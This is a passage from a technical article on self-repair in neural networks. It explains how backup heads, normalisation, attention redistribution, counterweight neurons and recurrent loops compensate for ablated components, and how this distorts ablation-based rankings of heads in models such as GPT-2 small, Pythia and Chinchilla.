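| Total margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers' direct contribution was 2.52 and the model lost only 0.28 without them, so the rest of the network restored 2.24, or 89%. About half of that came from the eight backups, and the rest came from heads that were neither name movers nor backups. The net contribution of these other heads opposed the correct name before the removal and supported it afterwards. Wang and colleagues had seen part of this change. After they removed the name movers, the negative name movers opposed the correct name less, and one even began to support it. The usual account, in which eight backups replace three name movers, therefore leaves out about half of the compensation.

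Freezing gives a similar result. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Without freezing, the backups' direct contribution had risen by 1.11, so other parts of the network must have made up for roughly half of that rise when the backups were frozen.

They also compared the effect of removing heads together with the sum of the effects of removing them one at a time:

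| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together produces the 1.9-fold excess over the summed single effects mentioned in the previous section. A random set of eleven heads showed almost no such excess. If we treat each group as one node, their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, larger than either group's own effect.

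Removing all eleven heads, including the eight known backups, still leaves a margin of 1.27, about half the original. Those heads contributed 3.09 directly in the intact model, so the rest of the network makes up 1.79 of that. The eight backups are therefore not a full list of the nodes that can compensate.

### Whole layers in a larger model

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step. Training this way favors networks with spare parts. They didn't know whether backups would also appear on other tasks.

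In 2023, McGrath and colleagues tested a different task in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. The 1,209 prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, at the last token only, by replacing its output with the same layer's output on other prompts. Replacements from single prompts gave noisy results, so they used 15 prompts for each ablation. They measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest.

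"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports the same kind of compensation, and names it after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The paper acknowledges that the name is not quite right, since the model still loses something on average. In one example, removing the attention layer at depth 18 made the attention layer at depth 20 contribute more to the prediction, while the other attention layers barely changed. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation, although it may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small.

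To put a number on it, McGrath and colleagues computed the direct effect of every later layer twice, once in the intact run and once after the ablation, and added up the differences:

compensatory effect = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

Suppose the removed layer contributed 2 to the logit. After the removal, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and an MLP layer that was subtracting 1 now subtracts only 0.6. The compensatory effect is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so the later layers restored 70% of what the removed layer contributed.

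Compensation was strongest at middle depths, where later layers offset about 70% of the loss from ablation. On most prompts and for most layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. Outside the late layers, the two measures were poorly correlated.

At layer 23 of 32, the straight line they fitted between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. This means that the size of the compensation was very predictable from the size of the direct effect, not that the model restored 92% of the loss. If later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the line would explain 100% of the variance. The slope of the line shows how much of the loss is restored, and it was below 1 at every layer past the thirteenth, so compensation there was incomplete.

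The measure is informative only for the middle layers. Early layers have almost no direct effect for later layers to restore, even though removing them does a lot of damage. The last layers have few layers after them to compensate. The 70% figure applies to the middle of one model on one kind of prompt, and it counts both layers that contribute more and layers that subtract less. At layer 23, nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs that subtracted less.

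### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a large intervention, and both of these tasks use narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda suspected that smaller ablations might give cleaner results. In 2024, they removed attention heads one at a time from Pythia-1B and ran the model on a million tokens of its training text. They repeated the experiment on other models, including GPT-2 and other sizes of Pythia, with fewer tokens for some.

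For each token, they recorded the logit of the actual next word. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated self-repair as in the first section, by subtracting the change in the head's direct effect from the change in the logit. The head's output on unrelated text contains almost no information about the next word, so the change in its direct effect is roughly minus the original direct effect.

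Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the right word's logit. If the rest of the model doesn't respond, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.5 and self-repair is 0. If the logit rises by 0.1, self-repair is 0.1 − (−0.5) = 0.6, which is more than the head contributed. If it falls by 0.8, self-repair is −0.3, because the removal also made later nodes contribute less. Rushing and Nanda call this case breakage and did not study it.

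Each head matters on only a small share of tokens, so an average over all tokens would mostly describe cases in which the head did very little. The comparison of models therefore covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. This selection shows what happens when a head has a large effect, but it also favours tokens on which several parts of the model promote the same next word. On those tokens, removing one part makes the final normalisation boost the others, which counts as self-repair. The results may not apply to tokens on which a head has a moderate effect.

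Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair. The effect even appeared in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where only the final normalisation comes after a head. Self-repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still caused a small but noticeable drop.

Rushing and Nanda found that the share of a late head's direct effect that models restored differed greatly from head to head, so they reject the idea that it is about 70% for every late head. The share also differed from token to token for the same head. In Pythia-410M, they plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads. Two of the heads showed clear self-repair on average, but on individual tokens it could be far smaller or far larger than the direct effect. When it was larger, the model predicted the right word better without the head.

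Another of the four heads, head 14 in layer 20, often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect was not clearly related to how much the logit changed after ablation. Rushing and Nanda think the model may restore nearly everything that some heads contribute.

This much variation makes averages hard to interpret. In the example above, the head's self-repair was 0.6 on one token and −0.3 on another. The average is 0.15, or 30% of the direct effect, but the model didn't restore 30% on either token. Percentages for single tokens are also unstable. If a head's direct effect is 0.01 and the rest of the network changes the logit by 0.05, self-repair is 500%. Rushing and Nanda found extreme values like this and mostly avoided giving percentages.

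Rushing and Nanda measured only how well a model restores direct effects, so their method reveals little about heads that matter because later heads use their output. They mention informally that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, and the heads that supply them with the previous token don't seem to undergo self-repair.

### A search that found no backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup and did not find a substantial one. They studied how models distinguish living from non-living things. The next word probably names a person after "The victim was examined by the", but is more likely to name a thing or an event after "The victim was blinded by the". They measured the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things. They tested GPT-2 small,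 Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, each only on sentence pairs it got right.

They ablated connections between nodes instead of whole nodes. To do this, a researcher changes what one node receives from another while leaving the first node's output to all the others alone. Punzo and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each connection mattered, ranked the connections, and kept the smallest top-ranked set that carried enough of the behaviour. They scored a set by its faithfulness:

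faithfulness = (patched − inanimate) / (animate − inanimate)

Here "animate" and "inanimate" are the model's scores on the two sentences. "Patched" is its score on the inanimate sentence when the chosen connections carry the values they had on the animate one. Faithfulness is 1 if those connections account for the whole difference between the two scores and 0 if they account for none of it. Each model's circuit had to reach at least 0.85.

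Punzo and colleagues then deleted the circuit and reran the search on the remaining connections. If the model had a compact backup, the new search should have found it. They did the same after deleting only the 20 top-ranked connections. The last column below comes from a separate test in which they ablated only those 20 connections.

| Model | Best new circuit, whole circuit deleted | Best new circuit, top 20 deleted | All other connections kept, top 20 ablated |
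|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0002 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0001 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.00003 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The last two columns are nearly the same. Without the top 20 connections, the rest of the model could do very little of the task, so even a perfect search would have found almost nothing. The damage was also specific to those connections. When Punzo and colleagues ablated other sets of 20 high-ranking connections, faithfulness never fell below 0.58.

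By contrast, removing the name movers reduced the margin by only 11%. Both studies include GPT-2 small, so the model alone can't explain the difference. The task may explain some of it, but the ablations also removed different parts of the computation.

The name movers come at the end of their circuit, so when a researcher removes them, other heads can still use the information about which name to copy. In the animacy circuits, the connection from the input to the first MLP layer ranks near the top, and that layer seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Cutting this connection may deprive any backup of the information it needs. Removing only the late MLPs that contribute most directly to the animate–inanimate difference would match the name-mover experiment more closely.

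Results from the name task fit this explanation. Gong and colleagues found that removing the S-inhibition heads, which act before the name movers, lowered the margin by 1.31, more than four times as much as removing the name movers did.

The deleted circuits may also have contained the backups. The circuits for GPT-2 small, Llama and Gemma included 7% to 13% of all connections. In the name task, the eight backups contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so a search that keeps this many connections could easily include partly active backups along with the nodes they back up. Deleting only the top 20 connections makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

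The replacement values may matter too. Punzo and colleagues replaced the values from one sentence with those from its opposite, so later nodes received a normal signal for the wrong answer. A backup that responds to a missing signal might not respond to a wrong one. Punzo and colleagues list other backups that the test could miss: one spread over too many connections to count as compact, one that appears only on other kinds of text, and one that a different measure of performance would reveal.

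The animacy study therefore gives good evidence that these four models can't easily replace the start of this computation, but much less evidence about whether they can replace the end of it.

### What this does to a ranking of heads

Researchers often rank heads by how much damage ablating each one does. But models restore a larger share of some heads' contributions than of others', so a head that contributes more can rank below one that contributes less, as node A did in the first section. If models restored the same share of every head's contribution, such as 70%, the measured effects would shrink but the order would stay the same.

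Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. Based on figures from Gong and colleagues, an average name mover contributes 0.84 directly to the margin and an average backup contributes 0.07, a twelvefold difference. Ablating one head at a time lowers the margin by an average of about 0.10 for name movers and 0.05 for backups, only a twofold difference.

Ablation is even less reliable for comparing groups of heads. Removing the three name movers does less than a quarter as much damage as removing the S-inhibition heads. Gong and colleagues also picked random sets of three heads to match the damage from removing the name movers, and removing these sets lowered the margin by 0.30. By this measure, the heads that write the answer look no more important than some arbitrary set of three. When they ranked the other 141 heads by how much ablating each one changed the model's predictions, none of the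 eight backups made the top 20.

A ranking of heads by ablation effect is closer to a ranking of how hard each head is to replace. It is useful for choosing which heads to delete without harming the model, but it can mislead someone who wants to know which heads produced the answer.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried about this for studies that only need to separate important heads from unimportant ones. A few heads usually have very large effects and most have tiny ones. If one head contributes 10 and another 0.1, the first still ranks far ahead after the model restores 70% of its contribution. They expect errors mainly for heads near the cut-off, and when the model restores everything or overshoots. But the name movers show that such cases can include the heads a study is looking for. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, a cut-off at 5% of the margin would be 0.13, and the average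 name mover would fall below it.

Using more prompts makes the estimate of a node's effect more precise, but it doesn't correct for compensation, which biases the estimate downward as well as adding noise. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the more important a node is, the more likely the network is to withstand its removal. If they are right, the largest underestimates will tend to affect the most important nodes. They still think that total effects carry some useful information about importance, because compensation was usually incomplete in the model they studied.

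Compensation can also affect which nodes are kept when a program simplifies a network automatically. McGrath and colleagues came across the Hydra effect while trying to automate ablation studies. Suppose a program deletes each node in turn and makes the deletion permanent if the output barely changes. In the three-node example from the previous section, with a perfect backup, it might start with A. The output stays at 1, so A is removed. Deleting B then drops the output to 0, so the program keeps B. The finished circuit contains the backup and omits the node that produced the output in the intact network. If the program had started with B, it would have kept A instead.

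## Does a backup switch on, or was its effect there all along?

A model can lose less than the removed node contributed because a spare node starts performing that node's function, or because arithmetic the model performs on every input makes up part of the loss without any node changing its function.

### Normalisation rescales what is left

Suppose a residual stream has 4 units in the direction of the right answer, 3 of them written by one head, and 4 units at right angles to that direction. The stream's length is √(4² + 4²) = 5.66. The model divides by this length, so the right answer scores 4 / 5.66 = 0.707.

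Removing the head shrinks the stream from 5.66 to √(1² + 4²) = 4.12, so the score is 1 / 4.12 = 0.243. If the model still divided by 5.66, the score would be 1 / 5.66 = 0.177. The difference of 0.066 is about 12% of the head's direct effect, and it counts as self-repair even though every other node's output is unchanged.

If S is the old length and S′ the new one, a formula from Rushing and Nanda simplifies to:

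repair by normalisation = (S / S′ − 1) × (score that remains when S is fixed)

Here the product is 0.372 × 0.177 = 0.066. So normalisation amplifies the combined effect of the remaining nodes. If that effect favours a wrong answer, a residual stream with a smaller norm makes the result worse.

Rushing and Nanda tested whether ablation shrinks the stream, using a head in Pythia-160M that they chose because it shows the effect well. On the tokens where this head mattered most, S was larger than S′ 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and always under zero ablation. For another head, in the last attention layer, only normalisation could change in response to ablation. Zeroing that head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been helping.

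They estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after capping each token's percentage between 0 and 100. Elsewhere they describe normalisation's contribution as up to about 30% of self-repair, which is a different fraction. If a model restored 60% of a direct effect and normalisation supplied 30 of those 60 percentage points, normalisation would account for half of the self-repair. They treat the 30% estimate as only a rough indication.

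Normalisation doesn't explain the backups in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations with the normalisation divisors fixed at their values from the intact model. The eight backups kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects, while the average growth among the other heads fell below zero.

### Attention moves to another copy

An attention head uses a function called softmax to turn each position's score into a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose two positions have equal scores and carry the value 1, while a third carries 0 and gets almost no weight. The weights are about 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the head outputs about 1. If we remove the first score, its weight goes to the second position and the output is still about 1. If we remove both scores, all the weight goes to the third position and the output is 0.

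*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair. It happens inside a single head, so freezing the later nodes doesn't expose it.

Gradients miss it too. Let s be the weight on a position and g the amount by which the answer's logit rises per unit of weight there. Then a small nudge to that position's score changes the logit by

s × (g − weighted average of g over all positions)

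per unit of nudge. When every position with substantial weight carries the same information, g equals the average and the gradient is zero. A method based on gradients will then underrate every node that helped to produce those scores. Edin and colleagues' remedy is to recompute the softmax with flatter weights when they calculate gradients, so that positions with different information count for more in the average.

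To test this in practice, they ran Llama 3.2 1B on a fact-checking dataset and looked for heads in which several positions mattered. Ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately. They estimated these effects at the head, without running the rest of the model, so that later nodes couldn't also compensate. The experiment therefore shows that attention self-repair occurs, but not how much of a whole model's self-repair it explains.

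### Removing a signal also removes its opposition

In release (defined in the first section), ablating a node also removes the effect of another node that counteracted it. Suppose an early node adds 4 to the right answer's logit, and a later node always subtracts half of what the early node adds. Removing the early node lowers the logit by 2 instead of 4, because the later node's subtraction of 2 disappears too.

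If we instead replace the early node's output with −4, a signal for the wrong answer, the later node adds 2. It now supports the right answer while following the same rule as before.

Some attention heads work roughly like this. Callum McDougall and other researchers found that head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small lowers the logit of whatever token the model is predicting, which they call copy suppression. This head is one of the two negative name movers from the indirect object task. When a researcher removes the name movers, the prediction weakens and the head has less to suppress. Both negative name movers are among the 133 other heads that together supplied about half of the restored margin in Gong and colleagues' experiment, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of copy suppression.

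MLP neurons can also compensate by cancelling less of an earlier signal. Rushing and Nanda call a neuron that cancels part of an earlier signal an erasure neuron, and the loss of that cancellation anti-erasure. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and found the neuron that compensated most on each token. Usually, that neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation.

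A few neurons can produce much of this restored effect. On more than 40% of the tokens examined in Llama-7B, the top neuron in a layer of 11,008 restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the largest of 11,008 changes, picked after the fact, will always be sizeable. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that around 40% of neurons in the layer change slightly in directions that mostly cancel, so the top few can add up to more than the whole layer restored. They chose not to give a single figure for anti-erasure's share. The neurons involved also vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

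### Ablation as a dose

In 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that release of opposition is the general explanation. In their view, the nodes that seem to compensate were already responding to the removed node in the intact model, and ablation only reveals that response. Rushing and Nanda had earlier concluded that self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation.

An ordinary ablation compares only two conditions, signal present and signal removed, so it can't show whether another node responded gradually or switched on at some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They kept the pairs that each model judged correctly, between 478 and 598 per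 model. They then measured the margin between the average logit of words like "true" and that of words like "false", with the sign set so that a positive margin favours the correct verdict.

Each model had one or two neurons, called the core, that accounted for much of its verdict. Replacing the core's value with its value from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin. This swap removes support for the right verdict and adds support for the wrong one, so a neutral replacement would presumably remove only about half as much.

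They express every replacement value as a dose, λ. Suppose a core neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the neuron at 6, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, 4, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2. For any replacement value v,

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's value minus the original.

With standard ablations, the experimenter doesn't set the dose. Zero ablation gives the neuron above a dose of 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2, which overshoots the value for the wrong verdict. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 4, mean ablation gives it a dose of 0. But for a pair with values 5.5 and 5, the same average gives a dose of −5, because the two values are so close together. Ahmad and colleagues found mean ablation doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1. Resampling from a balanced mix of true and false statements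 gives a dose near +1 or −1, roughly at random.

### A straight line, within limits

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much other directions in the model contributed to the correct verdict. (Most of these directions were single MLP neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or of MLP layers.) They replaced a direction's value with its value on the partner statement, and recorded how far the margin fell. They found that this contribution, E, was roughly a straight line:

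E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ is the part of a direction's contribution that depends on the core. "Own" is what the direction contributes at the neutral dose, using information that reaches it by other routes. A direction is a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning it works against the core's signal, and a relay if its slope is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions from the weights alone, selecting those that promote or suppress words related to truth. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. That ratio applies to this selection and may not hold for nodes in general. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

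They fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the experiment at +½ and −½. The lines missed the new measurements by a median of 9% of each direction's range, and explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance. This is a decent fit, but joining the neighbouring measurements gave a quarter of the lines' squared error and a parabola gave a sixth, so the true responses bend slightly. For Gemma's strongest counterweight, the line gives a contribution of −1.06 on true statements in the intact model, but the measured value was −1.42.

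The measurement can also make a switch look like a gradual response, because E compares the direction's values on a statement and its partner, where the core has opposite doses, λ and −λ. A neuron might output nothing while the core's signal is positive and start to rise once the signal turns negative. At λ = ½ it outputs 0 on the statement and ½ on the partner, a difference of −½. At λ = −½ the values swap and the difference is ½. Plotted against the dose, these differences form a straight line, even though the neuron's response has a sharp kink at zero. The results on this task are therefore consistent with gradual responses but don't prove them.

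The slopes seem to reflect how the weights connect the core to each direction. Ahmad and colleagues used only the fixed weights to compare what the core writes to the stream with what each direction reads from it. Better matches tended to go with larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. We can't tell from the match whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay, and the match predicts a direction's total contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope. Still, the correlation would be hard to explain if the responses were only an artefact of the experiment. Ahmad and colleagues also found the same pattern of response in the base versions of all four models, so instruction training didn't create it.

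Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three strong counterweights they checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because swapping a value for a similar one doesn't shrink the stream the way deletion does, and the two percentages have different denominators. Ahmad and colleagues still recommend freezing the normalisation divisor in studies that delete nodes.

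### When opposition turns into support

Some counterweights changed sign. The table gives the contribution of one counterweight per model, summed over true and false statements. A negative number means the counterweight opposed the correct verdict.

| Model | Intact (λ = +1) | Full swap (λ = −1) | Far beyond (λ = −7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| Gemma | −2.14 | +1.09 | +3.94 |
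| Qwen | −5.74 | −1.01 | +8.73 |
| Mistral | −1.52 | +0.07 | +3.17 |

This looks like recruitment, and Ahmad and colleagues call it "backup recruitment" in their appendices, although their main argument is that nothing is recruited. A fixed rule, that the node always opposes the core, is enough to explain it. At a negative dose the core pushes towards the wrong verdict, so the node pushes towards the right one, just as the later node above added 2 when the early node wrote −4.

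The largest changes also lie outside the range the law covers. A dose of −7 gives the core a value far beyond its value on either statement, and the responses level off there. Only 10 of the 68 directions stay on their lines past −1. Qwen's counterweight still opposes the correct verdict after a full swap and changes sign only at doses its inputs would never produce.

The neutral dose matters more for the question of recruitment, because it removes the core's information without pushing the other way. A counterweight's contribution at that dose is just "own". The fitted value of "own" is zero or negative for about two thirds of the 52 counterweights, so those directions only stop opposing the answer or oppose it less. The remaining third support the answer at the neutral dose, and do so more than in the intact model. Most of these effects are in Llama and very small, but a few in Mistral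 are larger, including one attention direction that goes from about 0.22 to 0.30.

So even in this data, release of opposition doesn't describe every counterweight. A node only needs a negative slope to count as a counterweight, and a node that helps a little in the intact model and more after an ablation also has a negative slope.

### A backup can obey the same law

A node can be a dormant backup, as Gong and colleagues describe it, and still have a standing response to another node. Node B in the earlier three-node network outputs 1 − A. If A's output is the dose, this is the law with own = 1 and γ = −1. B outputs 0 in the intact network, but it is already responsive to A, since reducing A by 0.1 would raise B by 0.1.

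Even in the construction from Gong and colleagues' proof, the backup's contribution grows steadily as the primary signal falls. The network outputs q + (1 − q) × backup, where q is the primary signal and the backup always outputs 1, so the backup contributes 1 − q. The proof covers only scores that describe one node at a time in the intact model, so it does not rule out finding a backup by slightly changing the primary node and observing the backup.

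The real disagreement is therefore about the shape of the response and about what the node contributes once the primary signal has gone. Here are four idealised possibilities, with each node's contribution to the right answer:

| Node | λ = +1 | λ = +½ | λ = 0 | λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional backup | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Backup with a threshold | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
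| Backup that detects a missing signal | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The counterweight and the proportional backup have the same slope, but removing each node after the primary signal has gone distinguishes them. Removing the counterweight then has no effect, while removing the backup lowers the score by 1, its full contribution. Freezing the nodes at their intact values doesn't distinguish them, because a frozen counterweight's opposition stays in place, which lowers the score just as freezing a backup does.

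For the eight backups in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues' joint ablations provide this test. Removing the eight heads from the intact model lowered the margin by 0.30. Removing them after the three name movers had been removed lowered it by a further 1.02. A group of pure counterweights would have raised the margin in the first case and left it unchanged in the second. Together, these heads supported the answer all along, and did so more than three times as strongly once the name movers were gone. Reduced opposition from other heads may explain much of the remaining compensation, but it doesn't explain this increase in support.

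The backups already contributed directly to the margin in the intact model, though, so "dormant" is too strong. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output size tracked that of the name movers in the intact model. This ranking identified the backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.941 for their own method. The backups' response also grew as the researchers removed more name movers, which rules out a switch that turns on only when all of them are gone.

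Ahmad and colleagues tested the same circuit in finer steps. They dosed two of the three name movers by swapping the names in the sentence, and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven heads followed the law. All seven are counterweights by the slope definition, and five are usually labelled backups. Each head was compared with a fixed reference value, so a kink couldn't cancel out as it could on the true/false task. The lines also predicted the half doses well, with a median error of about a quarter of a standard error. This is good evidence against a sharp threshold, or a response to a missing signal, in the five heads labelled backups.

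The copy suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next steepest. Its slope makes up about two thirds of the total for the ten heads, but this isn't its share of self-repair, because some heads act through others and so their effects overlap.

Two of the other three heads barely responded. The response of the remaining head, the second negative name mover, first fell and then rose. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was reacting to the copy suppression head. When they dosed that head along with the name movers, the curve became nearly straight, while the slopes of the other heads changed much less. They came up with this explanation after seeing the exception, but the test could have contradicted it.

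A different kind of backup, a head that reacts only to the loss of all three name movers, would have gone unnoticed because the third was free to respond throughout. Something similar may happen in Mistral, where dosing both core neurons at once moved the counterweights by more than the sum of their separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the other neuron still carrying part of the signal when they dose only one. In Gemma, the joint response at a dose of −1 was slightly smaller than the sum, 0.43 against 0.47. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out a node that has almost no connection to the core in the intact model and activates only under ablation.

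One experiment could settle much of this for indirect object identification. A researcher would lower the dose of all three name movers together, in small steps from +1 to −1, and measure at each step how much removing each backup lowers the margin. A steady rise in this effect from the first step would indicate a proportional backup, and a flat stretch followed by a jump would indicate a threshold. A peak at the neutral dose would mean that the backup responds to a missing signal. Experiments that swap in the wrong name, as Ahmad and colleagues' did, would then be a poor way to find it.

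### What the label "backup" describes

"Backup" is the wrong name for a node that is a pure counterweight. Gemma's strongest counterweight raises words like "wrong", and its estimated contribution is still negative at the neutral dose. The change in its contribution after an ablation restores part of the margin, but deleting the node at that point would help the model give the right verdict.

The label "backup" fits the heads in GPT-2 small better, since the model comes to depend on them. But it describes only what they do in an ablation experiment on one set of prompts. Rushing and Nanda observed some of these heads moving names on ordinary text, with nothing ablated. They also fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups then began to move names too. This suggests that both groups respond to the same cue and that the earlier heads normally remove it, as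 the speculative iterative inference hypothesis would predict. On this reading, the backups are ordinary name-moving heads later in the model, and on these prompts the earlier heads have usually removed most of the cue before it reaches them.

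## How can compensation make a recurrent computation look feedforward?

While an ordinary language model produces a single token, signals only move forward, so only later nodes can compensate for an ablation. When nodes feed back on one another, the whole group can compensate. Its output may then settle so close to its value before the ablation that the nodes look independent, each adding a small share.

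### Ten units in a loop

Suppose ten identical units together represent an input x. Each unit fires at a rate r equal to the input minus S, the summed output of all ten:

r = x − S

This is a loop because the rates determine S and S determines the rates. Adding up the equation for n units gives S = n(x − S), so the sum settles at

S = nx / (n + 1)

With x = 1 and ten units, S is 10/11, or about 0.909, and each unit fires at 0.091.

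Removing one unit first lowers the sum to 0.818, a loss of 10%, because the other nine are still firing at 0.091. The smaller sum means less inhibition, so those nine speed up until each fires at 0.100. The sum then settles at 0.900, only 1% below its original value.

The recovery can be quick. If each unit moves 5% of the way to its target rate at every step, the gap between the sum and 0.900 halves each time, taking the sum from 0.818 to 0.859, 0.880, 0.890 and 0.895. A single unit moving towards a fixed target at the same rate would cover only 19% of the distance in those four steps.

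A one-way pool of 100 units, each adding 0.00909 without affecting the others, has the same total output as the loop, 0.909, and removing one unit also leaves 0.900. A researcher who recorded only the settled output would conclude in either case that each unit supplies 1% of it, which is right for the pool but ten times too low for the loop.

Removing more units would distinguish these two networks. Removing half, for example, cuts the pool's output by half but the loop's by only 8%. But a different one-way network matches the loop exactly. In this network, ten units each send a signal of 1 to a final node, which outputs u / (1 + u), where u is the number of signals it receives. Its output equals the loop's however many units remain, including 10/11 with all ten and 9/10 with nine. So a researcher who looks only at settled outputs can't detect the loop, even by ablating every combination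 of units.

Three other measurements distinguish the loop from the pool: the output just after the removal, the activity of the remaining nodes, and the loss when the researcher freezes those nodes.

| | Loop of 10 | One-way pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Output before removal | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Output just after removal | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| Settled output | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Rate of each survivor | rises from 0.091 to 0.100 | stays at 0.009 |
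| Loss with survivors frozen | 10% | 1% |

Cutting connections instead of removing units also reveals the loop. If a researcher cuts the feedback to one unit, that unit fires at 1, the sum rises to 1 and the other nine stop firing. The output rises by 10%, whereas removing the unit lowered it by 1%. Similarly, in the Space Invaders network, cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more harm than removing the neuron.

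### Compensation without a loop

The three measurements rule out simple redundancy, but they don't prove that there is a loop. Suppose signals travel only one way, from ten units that each output 0.091 and don't affect one another to a later node that adds 90% of any shortfall in their sum. Removing one unit lowers the sum to 0.818, and the later node adds 0.082, which brings the output to 0.900. The later node's activity rises, the output dips if that node takes a moment to respond, and freezing the node produces a loss of 10%.

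A researcher can distinguish the loop from a one-way network by removing each unit in turn while recording the other. In the loop, each unit speeds up when the other is removed. A one-way network can't produce both responses, because signals would have to travel in both directions between the units. The test assumes that a removal affects other units only through the lost output.

### Spiking networks that compensate at once

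Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, developed a full version of this idea for networks of spiking neurons. A later brain area reads the signal x from the network as a weighted sum of firing rates, x̂ = sum of Dᵢrᵢ, where Dᵢ is the fixed weight of neuron i. The network's rates minimise

E = (x − x̂)² + βC(r)

The first term is the error in the represented signal. C(r) is a penalty on firing, such as the sum of the squared rates, and β sets the weight of that penalty.

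The ten-unit model is the special case in which the cost is squared rates and β and every weight equal 1. For other values of β, the sum settles at nx / (n + β). At β = 0.01, removing one of the ten units causes a lasting loss of 0.011%, about a ninetieth of the loss at β = 1. If the other nine were frozen, removing it would still cause a loss of 10%. The settled output therefore reveals less about the units when the loop works better.

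In the spiking version, a neuron fires only when its spike would reduce E. If we ignore the cost term, its voltage is proportional to the remaining error:

Vᵢ = Dᵢ(x − x̂)

The input excites each neuron, and the network's estimate feeds back to inhibit it. If some neurons die, the estimate falls, the inhibition weakens and the survivors reach their firing threshold sooner. In the simplest example, two neurons each fire at 150 Hz to represent a signal of 300. When one dies, the other doubles its rate to 300 Hz.

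This compensation does not require synaptic plasticity (changes in connection strength). Barrett and colleagues simulated a network of 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons and removed three quarters of the excitatory ones, then three quarters of the inhibitory ones as well. The network still represented its signal accurately with the same readout weights. They predict that such compensation is faster than the time scale of spiking, so the dip in accuracy after neurons are removed may be too short to measure in practice.

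Barrett and colleagues calculated how losing neurons changes the tuning curves of the survivors, which describe how each neuron's firing rate depends on the stimulus. In a network that represents direction, survivors whose preferred directions are close to those of the lost neurons fire more, and their preferences shift towards the missing directions. A neuron's tuning curve after a lesion can therefore differ from the one it had before.

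In a larger model of visual cortex, with 288 neurons and weights fitted to natural images, no two neurons had similar enough weights for one to replace the other. The compensating changes were spread over many neurons, including some that had contributed little or nothing to the original representation. These neurons follow the same rule as all the others, though an experimenter might call them backups.

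Compensation also occurs without damage. When a stimulus drives one neuron's rate to zero, the other neurons' rates start to change more steeply with the stimulus, which puts a kink in their tuning curves.

### Where recovery fails

Barrett and colleagues call the limit of compensation the recovery boundary. In one simulation, 32 neurons represented two signals that could each be positive or negative. The network compensated for losing 25% of its neurons. After losing 50%, it had no neurons left with negative weights for the first signal, so it could not represent that signal when it was negative. It still represented the second signal well.

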